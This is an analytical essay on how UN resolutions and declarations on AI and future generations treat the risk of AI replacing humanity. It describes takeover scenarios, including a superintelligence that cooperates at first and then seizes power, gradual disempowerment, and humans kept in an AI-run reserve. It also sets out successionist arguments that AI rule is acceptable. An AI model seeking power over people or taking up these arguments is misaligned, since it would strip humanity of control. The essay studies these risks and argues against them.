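The Assembly adopted resolution 78/265 without a vote on 21 March 2024. The United States drafted it, and more than 120 other states sponsored it, according to SC Media's *UN resolution on AI encourages measures against malicious use*. It is about how AI can help countries reach the Sustainable Development Goals, the UN's 2030 targets in areas such as poverty, health and education. The sponsors also listed risks, including discrimination, false information, loss of privacy, accidents and "compound threats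 from malicious actors".

The strongest request is in paragraph 5, where the UN General Assembly called on states to "refrain from or cease the use of" AI systems that they cannot operate in line with human rights law, or that pose undue risks to human rights. An AI system that might kill everyone poses an undue risk to the right to life. But the paragraph covers only use, so, like the 2024 Declaration's wording on technology, it does not cover a system that escapes during training. A separate paragraph encourages states to have risks identified and tested during design and development, but it does not ask anyone to stop if the tests go badly.

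The resolution mentions human oversight once and gives the review of automated decisions as an example. If a bank's software refuses someone a loan, a person should be able to review the decision. This is a sensible rule, but it has little to do with keeping humanity in charge of its own future.

The United Nations reported that the American representative spoke of "existential" challenges from AI when she introduced the resolution, though the resolution itself does not use the word. In the fuller quotation in SC Media, her example was deepfakes that could undermine political debate, which shows that she was not referring to human extinction.

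China introduced resolution 78/311, which the General Assembly adopted on 1 July 2024. The resolution is about helping developing countries build and use AI, and it contains none of the seven terms. The Assembly described poverty as "the greatest global challenge for sustainable development". China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called the American resolution "more general" than China's and thanked the United States for its positive role, according to ABC News' *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support on closing the gap*.

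The United Nations' *Global Digital Compact* followed in September 2024. It covers digital technology in general, including internet access, data protection and AI. Like the 2024 Declaration, it is an annex to the Pact for the Future, but governments did little to connect the two. The Compact's paragraph on its foundations refers to the UN Charter, human rights law and the UN's development goals, but not to either declaration on future generations. The 2024 Declaration's commitment on technology does not mention the Compact. Their only real link is the Pact itself, which warns about existential risks in the text that precedes both annexes.

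Early in the Compact, states recognised that new technologies create "new risks for humanity, some of which are not yet fully known", and that they need to "ensure human oversight of technology". This passage fits a threat to everybody better than any other in the UN's texts on AI, because it concerns humanity as a whole and allows for dangers that nobody has yet identified. But "risks for humanity" could equally mean risks that many people face, such as fraud or unemployment. The stated purpose of human oversight is to advance sustainable development and human rights, with no mention of survival.

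This passage became stronger during the negotiations. The zero draft of the United Nations' *Global Digital Compact* opened with the milder statement that the "misuse and missed use" of digital technologies harms everyone. By revision 2, dated 26 June 2024, the text included "new risks for humanity". Other wording became weaker. Revision 2 still listed international humanitarian law among the Compact's foundations, but negotiators dropped it from that list in the final text and restricted the Compact to "the non-military domain".

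A separate resolution, *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications* (79/239), affirms that international law applies throughout the life cycle of military AI. The UN General Assembly adopted it on 24 December 2024 by 159 votes to 2, with 5 abstentions. Russia and North Korea had voted against it in committee. The risks it lists include an arms race, miscalculation, the escalation of conflicts and the spread of military AI to armed groups. Escalation between nuclear powers is one of the more plausible ways AI could contribute to the deaths of most people on Earth. For the risks it lists, the resolution only encourages states to "pursue efforts at all levels".

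### The scientific panel and the Global Dialogue

In the Compact, governments also decided to create a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. They negotiated the details from January to August 2025 and adopted them by consensus in resolution 79/325 on 26 August. In *UN Reaches Consensus on AI. Now Comes the Hard Part*, Mishra and Manger (2025) call the resolution a timely and substantive step when consensus is hard to find.

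The panel has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity, and no more than two may have the same nationality or employer. Each year they summarise existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI. The UN General Assembly wanted these reports to be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". The panel could therefore report that many researchers think AI could cause human extinction, but it could not recommend banning the systems that might do so.

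That restriction still leaves the AI panel room to influence policy. The UN's climate panel works under a similar one, and its first report, in 1990, helped bring about the climate convention two years later. The scientists described the problem and left governments to draw the conclusion. The AI panel could do the same for human survival if its members thought the evidence good enough. Its preliminary report appeared on 1 July 2026, according to Onmanorama (2026), an Indian news site.

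The Dialogue is an annual meeting of up to two days, held in Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027. "Robust human oversight" is one of its seven topics, along with safe systems, open-source software and the digital divide. The meeting usually produces only a summary by its two chairs, so governments can discuss oversight without agreeing to anything. The 2027 meeting is more important because its chairs must hold talks between governments on "common understandings on priority areas" for governing AI. These will feed into a review of the Compact in the Assembly's 82nd session, which begins in September 2027, a year before the session that reviews the 2024 Declaration. A government that wants the UN to recognise human survival as a priority in AI policy could propose it first in the 2027 talks.

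Neither the panel nor the Dialogue may deal with military AI, and negotiators tightened this limit from one draft to the next. Revision 2 of the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025) noted only that the Compact concerned the non-military domain. Revision 3 applied the limit to the new resolution, and revision 4, dated 17 July 2025, applied it to everything the panel and the Dialogue do. The scientists may therefore examine an AI system that a company sells to hospitals but not one that an army connects to its missiles, a gap that matters to anyone worried about human survival.

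### What governments and companies told the UN in 2026

By 2026 the agreement between the United States and China had broken down, at least in public. In September the two countries took opposite positions at a Security Council meeting, according to CNews' *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026). The American representative opposed global governance of AI and any transfer of responsibility to international organisations. China asked for restrictions and close cooperation for the sake of safety. Fu Cong, who had thanked the Americans two years earlier, now suggested that certain major powers wanted to preserve their technological superiority through monopoly and "digital hegemony". President Trump told the UN that the United States was well ahead of China and everyone else in AI and intended to stay ahead.

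The Associated Press reported that the heads of two leading AI companies, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, also briefed the Council that month and warned it about the risks. Their warnings may influence governments but do not count towards a customary rule, because companies are not states.

In November the Assembly's Second Committee, which deals with economic questions, voted 79 to 57 to approve a Russian draft resolution supporting the panel and the Dialogue. Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-sponsored it, and Brazil, India and China voted in favour, according to 72news.ru's *Комитет ГА ООН одобрил российскую резолюцию об искусственном интеллекте* (2026). Russian outlets report 42 abstentions, but EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), which relies on a UN press release, gives 47. The plenary vote was due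 in December.

According to Sputnik's *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026), the sponsors called for broader access to AI for developing countries, opposed its monopolisation by a few countries and companies, and excluded military uses. The United States and the European Union were among those that objected. Sputnik, which is Russian state media, presents the Western objections as pretexts, while EconoTimes describes the dispute as one about the UN's role in AI discussions. Either way, the governments were arguing about access to AI and where to discuss it, not about human survival.

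The UN has also put off its discussion of rules for AI weapons until 2028, according to a report in the newspaper *Vzglyad* cited by 72news.ru. The site adds that Russia's ambassador sees no reason for further limits on military AI.

### Why the texts are silent

Most UN members are developing countries, and the simplest explanation is that they had other priorities. For a government whose schools have no electricity, getting access to AI is more urgent than preventing a disaster that may never happen. The texts support this explanation. Both resolutions of 2024 are about development, and even the Dialogue's official purpose is to help AI contribute to the Sustainable Development Goals and close digital divides. JURIST's *UN General Assembly adopts draft resolution to bridge AI gap* (2024) reports that China argued for its resolution by saying that many countries do not get the full benefits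 of AI.

But this explains why governments included certain topics better than it explains why they omitted human survival. The American resolution is eight pages long and covers watermarks, copyright and linguistic diversity. Governments could easily have added a sentence on human survival without taking anything from the poor.

Perhaps some governments would have refused to accept such a sentence. The Friedrich Naumann Foundation, a German political foundation, reports that the Compact became vaguer with each revision because states wanted a broad consensus. That is plausible for the Compact as a whole, but its negotiators made the text more specific when they added "new risks for humanity". The need for consensus also does not explain why the Russian draft of 2026 lacks such a sentence. Its sponsors were prepared to win by a divided vote, so they could have included one, but they chose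 to address access and monopoly instead.

Governments may also have doubted that AI could cause extinction, though they had heard the claim. In June 2023 António Guterres told reporters that scientists had called AI an existential threat on a par with nuclear war, and that the world must take their warnings seriously. That November, 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration at Bletchley Park in England that warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable AI models. Four months later the United States presented its resolution at the UN without any such phrase. Some governments were thus willing to mention catastrophe in a small meeting about safety but did not do so in the Assembly. Doubt may still have played a part, since a catastrophe need not kill everyone and most UN members were not at Bletchley. Its influence is hard to measure because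 diplomats seldom say in public that they think a danger is imaginary.

Another explanation, which the wording supports more clearly, is that the drafters thought of AI as a tool. Resolution 78/265 attributes risks to the "improper or malicious" design and use of AI systems, and so to careless or malicious people. UNESCO's delegates wrote that humans "can resort to" AI systems when they make decisions. If AI is a tool, the sensible questions are who owns it, who may use it and who pays when it breaks, and governments dealt with all of these at length. Someone who thinks AI can injure its owner but not replace them will ask for human oversight and see no need for a promise about human survival.

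The exclusion of military AI probably mattered too. States' earlier warnings about human survival came mostly from negotiations on nuclear weapons. The diplomats who drafted the civilian AI texts worked in a different setting and carefully excluded military uses, which left out the subject that usually makes governments think about the end of humankind.

The texts give the most support to the priority on development and the idea of AI as a tool. The two reinforce each other, since it makes sense to distribute a useful tool as widely as possible. Neither amounts to a decision that human survival is unimportant.

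### Proposals for red lines

Outside the UN, scientists and campaigners have proposed prohibitions that would partly fill the gap. They usually call these prohibitions "red lines", meaning things that no AI system may do, or that no one may use AI to do, whatever the benefits.

In March 2024 a group of Western and Chinese scientists, including the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, agreed in Beijing on a list of red lines for AI. One is that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. Another is that no AI system should take actions that unduly increase its own power and influence. The second comes closer to forbidding AI from replacing humanity than anything in the UN's texts, because a system could not take over humanity's role without gaining a great deal of power. But it is difficult to apply, because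 somebody would have to decide when a gain in influence became undue. Even a program that wins more and more customers for its owner gains some influence.

In September 2025, more than 200 public figures and experts signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which the Nobel Peace Prize winner Maria Ressa presented to the UN General Assembly. The signatories asked governments to agree on clear, verifiable red lines, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. The organisers suggested, for example, bans on letting AI systems control nuclear weapons and on building systems that people cannot shut down immediately if they lose control of them. Governments were far from such an agreement when the Second Committee voted in November 2026, as the United States opposed global governance of AI and the Assembly was divided even over access to AI.

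UNESCO's members have already accepted two red lines on AI, however. In 2021 they wrote that nobody should use AI systems for social scoring or mass surveillance. In November 2024, President Biden and President Xi affirmed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both examples suggest that governments agree more easily on specific prohibitions than on general principles. Governments could ban AI systems that nobody can switch off without agreeing on whether humankind has a duty to continue, and a government could support the ban simply because it wanted to remain in power.

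### What silence means in law

If a UN text on AI does not mention the replacement of humanity, that does not mean the text permits it. An argument to the contrary comes from the 1927 *Lotus* case, about a collision between a French and a Turkish ship, in which the Permanent Court of International Justice held that restrictions on the independence of states cannot be presumed. Lawyers often summarise this as the rule that states may do whatever international law does not forbid. On that view, a state is free to bring about AI replacement if no rule forbids it.

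The rule helps such a state less than it seems to. In 2010 the International Court of Justice found that Kosovo's declaration of independence had not violated international law, because no rule prohibited it. Judge Bruno Simma agreed with most of the opinion but criticised this reasoning as outdated. He argued that the law can be deliberately neutral on a subject, and that it does not necessarily allow every act it does not prohibit. His view seems better here, because governments that negotiated about digital divides did not consider whether anyone may replace humanity, so one cannot read an answer either way into what they wrote.

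The UN's texts on AI also leave existing duties in place. UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence states that nobody may interpret it as approval for acts contrary to human rights or human dignity. The texts do not mention extinction, but a company that built a system likely to kill everyone could not use that omission as a defence, because the states that regulate it would still have to protect the right to life.

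The six texts on AI contain no sign that governments believe international law already obliges them to preserve humankind from AI, and this makes a prohibition harder to prove. A text on the very subject is a natural place to look for evidence that states accept a customary rule, and if governments held this belief, at least one of the six would probably reflect it. The absence is only modest evidence, because people often leave out what they take for granted, but anyone who claims that such a rule exists has to find the evidence elsewhere.

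## Five ways AI could replace humanity, tested against the declarations

The UN's texts on AI do not mention AI replacement, so a government that objected to it would have to rely on the two declarations on future generations. Since neither is binding, "breach" means only that somebody has not followed a declaration. AI replacement may not breach either declaration if AI systems can count as humankind, because humankind would then continue after they took over.

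### Whether AI systems could be humankind

Some people who welcome AI successors regard them as humanity's children. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the American roboticist Hans Moravec imagined the human race losing its place to "its own artificial progeny". He argued that people inherit culture as well as genes, and that we increasingly store it outside our bodies, in libraries and computers. He expected that once machines could maintain, reproduce and improve themselves, they would pass culture on to later machines without us. In a 1995 interview with *Wired*, which Elon University reproduces in a database of predictions, he said that robots "will be a continuation of us". He thought they would not make us extinct, just as children do not make their parents' generation extinct.

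Richard Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta and a Turing Award winner, gave a four-step argument for succession in a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel:

1. No government or organisation can decide for humanity as a whole how the world should be run.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at human-level intelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power.

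Sutton concludes that AI systems, or humans augmented by AI, will inevitably succeed us. He thinks it is "our choice" whether to count AI systems as part of humanity. In his view, we can call them our offspring and be proud, or say they are not us and be horrified. BetaKit's *Richard Sutton warns against “centralized control” of AI regulation based on fear* quotes him as saying we shouldn't think of AI as "a new and alien thing".

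The declarations offer this view a little support. The 2024 definition of future generations does not contain the word "human", and the term "humankind" in Article 3 of the 1997 Declaration might include a successor that carried on human culture.

The case against is much stronger. Article 6 names the human species, so using technology to end *Homo sapiens* would go against it even if machines counted as humankind under Article 3. The 2024 Declaration's promises of health care and education make no sense for software. The Maastricht Principles, written by experts, also base future people's rights on their belonging to "the human family".

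The drafting history supports the same conclusion. Saruwatari Zavala lists preserving the human species' cultural and genetic heritage among the main concerns of the texts on future generations. Moravec's machines would inherit only the cultural heritage. He also wrote that cultural change would have "swept away" the human race, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the machines would continue it.

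States have not adopted a text that calls AI systems human, and a reader of the existing texts cannot make that choice for them. Sutton is right that people could choose to call AI systems human, and states could adopt a text that did so. But the label would settle little about whether to hand those systems power. As Patel told Sutton, the Nazis were human too, and we would still worry about handing power to a future generation of Nazis.

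### Digital copies of human minds

It is harder to decide whether digital copies of people would count as humankind. In *Robot* (1999), Moravec predicted that many of our descendants would transfer their minds into machines to try to become immortal. Nobody can do this yet, and nobody knows whether such a copy would be conscious. Suppose a copy of a woman called Ruth remembers Ruth's childhood, loves Ruth's husband and insists that she is Ruth. If she is conscious, running on a computer would be a weak reason to deny her the "dignity of the human person" that Article 3 protects.

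A world of such copies would not necessarily perpetuate humankind. The copy is not a member of the human species. She doesn't belong to a future generation either, because copying people who already exist creates no new generation. Engineers would have to create one by designing new minds or altering existing ones.

The copies might also become less human over time. Moravec thought that a mind aspiring to immortality "must be prepared to adapt constantly from the inside", whether it began as a human or an artificial creation. After centuries of these changes, it might be impossible to tell which minds had once been human.

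On the most defensible view, a faithful, conscious copy could be a human person, but a population made up only of copies would not be humankind as the 1997 Declaration uses the word.

### AI kills everyone

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes a school of thought it calls the extinction doctrine, which includes both sudden and gradual routes to disaster. In the sudden version, a single superintelligent system cooperates at first and then seizes power. Suppose such a system kills everyone within a few months.

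This goes against both sentences of Article 3, and against Article 6 because a technology ended the species. The developers who built the AI system without adequate care are in breach, as are the governments that let them. The system is not, because the duties fall on people and their institutions. Only governments can breach the 2024 Declaration, in this case its ninth commitment (mitigating the risks of technology) and its fourth action (using foresight to avoid risks).

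The developers' best defence is that they were striving to save humankind. They might have believed that a more reckless competitor would otherwise build the same system first, taken every precaution they could think of, and failed. This could be a good defence under the first sentence of Article 3, which requires only an effort. It is weaker under the second sentence, which forbids undermining human life "in any way whatsoever", and it fails if the developers knew their precautions were inadequate. A government has an easier defence under the 2024 Declaration, since a modest safety law may be enough.

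### People gradually lose influence and dwindle

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that humanity could lose control without any AI system trying to seize it. They think economies and governments serve people fairly well today because they depend on them. In the United States, about 60% of national income goes to workers, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and even a dictator has to worry that his troops will refuse to shoot.

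If AI systems do this work better and more cheaply, companies and governments that keep using people will lose out to those that don't. Citizens may keep the vote, but their government will have less reason to care about them. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to states that live on oil revenue and can ignore their taxpayers.

Kulveit and colleagues warn that taxing AI companies to give everyone an income could make matters worse, because people would rely on a state that no longer needed them.

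Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In "relative disempowerment", people stay comfortable, or even get richer, but no longer decide where the economy is going. In "absolute disempowerment", AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until many can't afford necessities. People might also have fewer children, perhaps because housing had become too expensive or AI companions had replaced partners. Kulveit and colleagues consider extinction plausible. They quote a very high personal estimate by the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who put the chance of extinction through a gradual handover at 50% and expected the last people to die between 2040 and 2050.

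*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they all assume uninterrupted technological progress. This is a weakness, because a financial crash or a war could interrupt that progress and give people time to change course. But this scenario is harder to dismiss because it does not require a sudden leap in what AI can do.

People would first breach Article 2, on freedom of choice, and would later breach Article 3 if they let humankind dwindle towards extinction. No single company would be responsible. A collective duty on "the present generations" is usually easy to evade, but it suits a harm that results from millions of separate decisions. Governments would still be most to blame, because they can change the rules for all companies at once.

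The 2024 Declaration is more useful here than in the sudden case. In its third action, the leaders encouraged measures of progress beyond gross domestic product (GDP). Kulveit and colleagues think GDP could grow rapidly while people lose influence, so they want to track AI's share of the economy and the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make. A government that relied on growth figures alone could miss this loss. The tenth commitment, on demographic trends, adds little.

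A government could reply that nobody undermined anything. Companies bought better tools, consumers preferred cheaper goods, and couples decided how many children they wanted. The government could even cite the ninth commitment, in which states pledged to harness the benefits of new technology. This argument is persuasive at first, when it is hard to tell useful automation from a loss of human influence. It weakens as the loss becomes visible, but by then the loss may be impossible to reverse. The duty under Article 2 is therefore useful only if governments act on it while the evidence is still uncertain.

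### The last generation has no children

Suppose everyone alive freely decides not to have children and leaves their cities, farms and power stations to AI systems. The last people die peacefully of old age.

Article 3 of the 1997 Declaration is the only provision that clearly applies. A generation that agreed to be the last would not be striving to perpetuate humankind, though the article does not require any individual to have children. Such a generation would break no promise in the 2024 Declaration. The best argument that the 1997 Declaration permits the choice is that Article 2 gives freedom of choice to present generations as well as future ones.

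### People become uploaded or merged beings

*Are ‘mind children’ the future of reproduction?* (Spinney, 2026) reports that the host of a Silicon Valley dinner party told his guests they were the last generation of humans who would need to think about "procreating biologically". He expected people to upload their minds instead. Others expect people to merge with AI more gradually, for example through brain implants. According to *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun* (Torres, 2026), OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, wrote in May 2026 that the company wanted to build tools to "augment and elevate people", not entities to replace them.

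Augmentation and replacement are easy to distinguish at the extremes. A woman with a memory implant who has human children is continuing humankind, and neither declaration forbids the implant. If every human body is gone and only software remains, people have breached Article 6 and probably the second sentence of Article 3. The companies that sold uploading and the governments that let it spread to everyone would be responsible. Their responsibility is clearest if people had little choice, for example because employers would hire only uploads. If a large group refused and went on living as before, humankind would continue, so there would be no breach of Article 3 in that respect.

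The 2024 Declaration is less helpful. Under it, governments should mitigate the risks of uploading, as with any new technology, and the leaders who adopted it wanted a world "where human dignity is ensured". But they did not promise to preserve the human body or species.

Supporters of uploading would reply that nobody has died and nobody's dignity has suffered. They could add that "undermined" implies damage, and that a healthier, longer-lived form of human life is not damaged. This argument depends on the copies being conscious, because otherwise universal uploading would kill everyone.

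### A small population survives under AI rule

Suppose 10,000 people live in a reserve run by AI systems. They are healthy and have children, but they decide nothing important. Kulveit and colleagues compare people in this position to cattle on an industrial farm, "fed and housed by systems they neither comprehend nor influence".

This breaches Article 2, and arguably the duty to maintain humankind in Article 3. Those who gave up control or failed to prevent its loss are responsible. Their descendants in the reserve also belong to a "present generation" and inherit its duties, but can do little to fulfil them.

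Under the 2024 Declaration, governments would have failed to mitigate the risks of technology. They would also have failed to carry out their second action, which includes creating "generations of citizens that are agents of positive change".

The strongest counterargument is that AI rule might be the safest way to keep humankind in existence. People have built weapons that could kill most of humankind, and a competent guardian would take those weapons away. If humankind would last a million years in the reserve but only another thousand in freedom, supporters of AI rule could claim that the reserve satisfied Article 3 better.

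### The results compared

| Case | 1997 Declaration | 2024 Declaration |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills everyone | Breach of Articles 3 and 6, though people who took every reasonable precaution have a defence | Breach of commitment 9 if governments did not mitigate the risk |
| People gradually lose influence and dwindle | Breach of Article 2, then of Article 3 | Possible breach of commitment 9 and action 3 |
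| The last generation has no children | Conflict with Article 3 for the generation as a whole, but no breach by individuals | No clear breach |
| People become uploaded or merged beings | Breach of Article 6 and probably Article 3 if no biological humans remain; otherwise usually no breach | No clear breach unless governments ignored the risks |
| A small population survives under AI rule | Breach of Article 2 and arguably of Article 3 | Breach of commitment 9 if governments did not mitigate the risk, and failure to carry out action 2 |

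The results for the last generation and the small population are the most open to dispute, because Articles 2 and 3 seem to conflict in both cases.

### Whether a generation may choose to be the last

Many supporters of succession want it to be voluntary. Sutton told Patel that people should choose change rather than have it imposed on them, and Moravec said in 1995 that he only wanted to "give people a choice". If everyone freely chose to end humankind, it might seem patronising to cite a UNESCO declaration against their choice.

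But Moravec described the choices of customers, who would decide whether to buy a robot that cleaned the house, then one that learned, then one that seemed to love them. Someone can freely make each of these purchases without ever agreeing to the end of humankind. Sutton's position has a similar problem. If succession is inevitable, people cannot meaningfully choose it, and if no organisation can decide for humanity, none can consent on humanity's behalf.

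Article 2 also supports a voluntary end less than it first appears to. The delegates wanted "future as well as present generations" to choose their own systems, so one generation should not use its freedom to take away the next generation's. Similarly, an elected parliament may pass almost any law, but it could not defend abolishing all later elections as an exercise of democracy.

The comparison with parliament is imperfect because voters still exist after elections stop, whereas people who are never born don't lose a right to choose. Article 2 therefore doesn't prohibit a voluntary end to humankind, but it doesn't override the aim of Article 3 either.

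Having no children and handing the world to AI can be separate decisions. People can decline to have children and still control the power stations until the last of them dies. If they hand over control earlier, anyone who later decides to have children may find that AI systems have already taken the land and energy a new generation would need.

The 1997 Declaration therefore gives people a good reason to oppose either a policy of ending humankind or an early handover that would be hard to reverse.

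### Whether survival without freedom is enough

The people in the reserve have survived, and Sutton would question how much they have lost. He told Patel that most people already have little influence over who controls governments or atom bombs. An ordinary citizen today might not notice much difference if AI systems, rather than distant politicians, made the decisions.

But today's rulers depend on their citizens, and know that citizens can strike, withhold their taxes or overthrow them. According to Kulveit and colleagues, this dependence has protected people even under dictatorships. The AI systems that ran the reserve would need nothing from the people in it.

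The size of the population matters less than its freedom. If a pandemic left 10,000 survivors who governed themselves, they would still have the freedom of choice that Article 2 protects, and they could rebuild. Eight billion people living comfortably under AI systems they could not influence or remove would lack that freedom.

A defender of the reserve could point out that its inhabitants might have a rich culture, and Article 2 also covers preserving cultural diversity. Kulveit and colleagues, discussing a similar possibility, note that many Indigenous peoples in North America now have more ways than ever to express their culture, but little influence in the states where they live.

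The leaders who adopted the 2024 Declaration promised to safeguard Indigenous peoples' traditions and also their right to take part in decisions that affect their rights, because they did not think preserving culture was enough. The promise does not cover humankind as a whole, but the same reasoning applies to the people in the reserve, who would have their songs and festivals but no say in their future.

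The argument that AI guardians would keep humankind alive longest is harder to answer. Article 3 does not specify how much freedom people may give up for survival. But it requires respect for human dignity, and it is in the same declaration as Article 2, so it is better to read the two together than to let survival override everything else. A temporary emergency government run by AI might be acceptable if people could end it, but permanent rule that nobody could end would not be.

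### Whether the clause merely favours our own species

Sutton warned against the feeling that "we are here first" and that the future must therefore suit us. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, which reports on one of his talks, says he considers it unethical to treat powerful AI systems as mere slaves. On this view, the perpetuation clause is a prejudice, because it is a rule humans wrote in favour of humans.

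Daniel Faggella, another supporter of succession, bases his case on consciousness. *The people who want AI to replace humanity*, a Vox newsletter, describes a talk in which he called humanity a torch carrying the "flame of consciousness". He asked whether we shouldn't let AI carry the flame if it could take it much further and have experiences better than any of ours.

*The Memetics of AI Successionism* argues that such ideas appeal to people because the risks of AI are painful to think about, and it is a relief to believe that replacement would be desirable, heroic or inevitable. This explanation may well be true, but it does not refute Faggella, because people can hold a correct belief for comforting reasons.

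A better reply is that a duty to continue humankind need not deny value to other minds. A government can pay for Welsh-language schools without implying that Welsh is better than English. UNESCO's delegates wanted to preserve other species as well as our own, so they evidently did not think that only humans mattered. Faggella's argument also does not show why humans would have to disappear from the Earth, even if AI could spread consciousness across the galaxy.

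*Eigenism* (2026) presents an ethical theory that values AI systems but still opposes replacement. The theory gives individuals, "whether human or artificial", the most moral weight when they bring something irreplaceable to their community. Billions of interchangeable AI agents would therefore not automatically outweigh a smaller number of people. The theory also favours restricting AI systems' autonomy until they have become part of the community, which Sutton would probably consider unfair to them.

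The declarations still give humans some preference. If people and conscious AI systems needed the same land and energy, Article 3 would be a reason to keep enough for humankind to continue, and neither declaration offers the AI systems a similar guarantee. The clause is about humankind's survival, and most people would accept that a group may refuse to die out for the benefit of another. The preference would be hard to defend if it meant that any human convenience outweighed any harm to an AI system, but the clause does not extend that far.

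A commenter in the online debate *Alignment and succession* objects that it is illegitimate to rule out every form of succession now, when we know so little about what makes minds valuable. That uncertainty is also a reason to keep humankind going, because people can reconsider if they later discover that some form of succession would be good, but they cannot undo the end of humankind if they turn out to have been wrong about AI minds.
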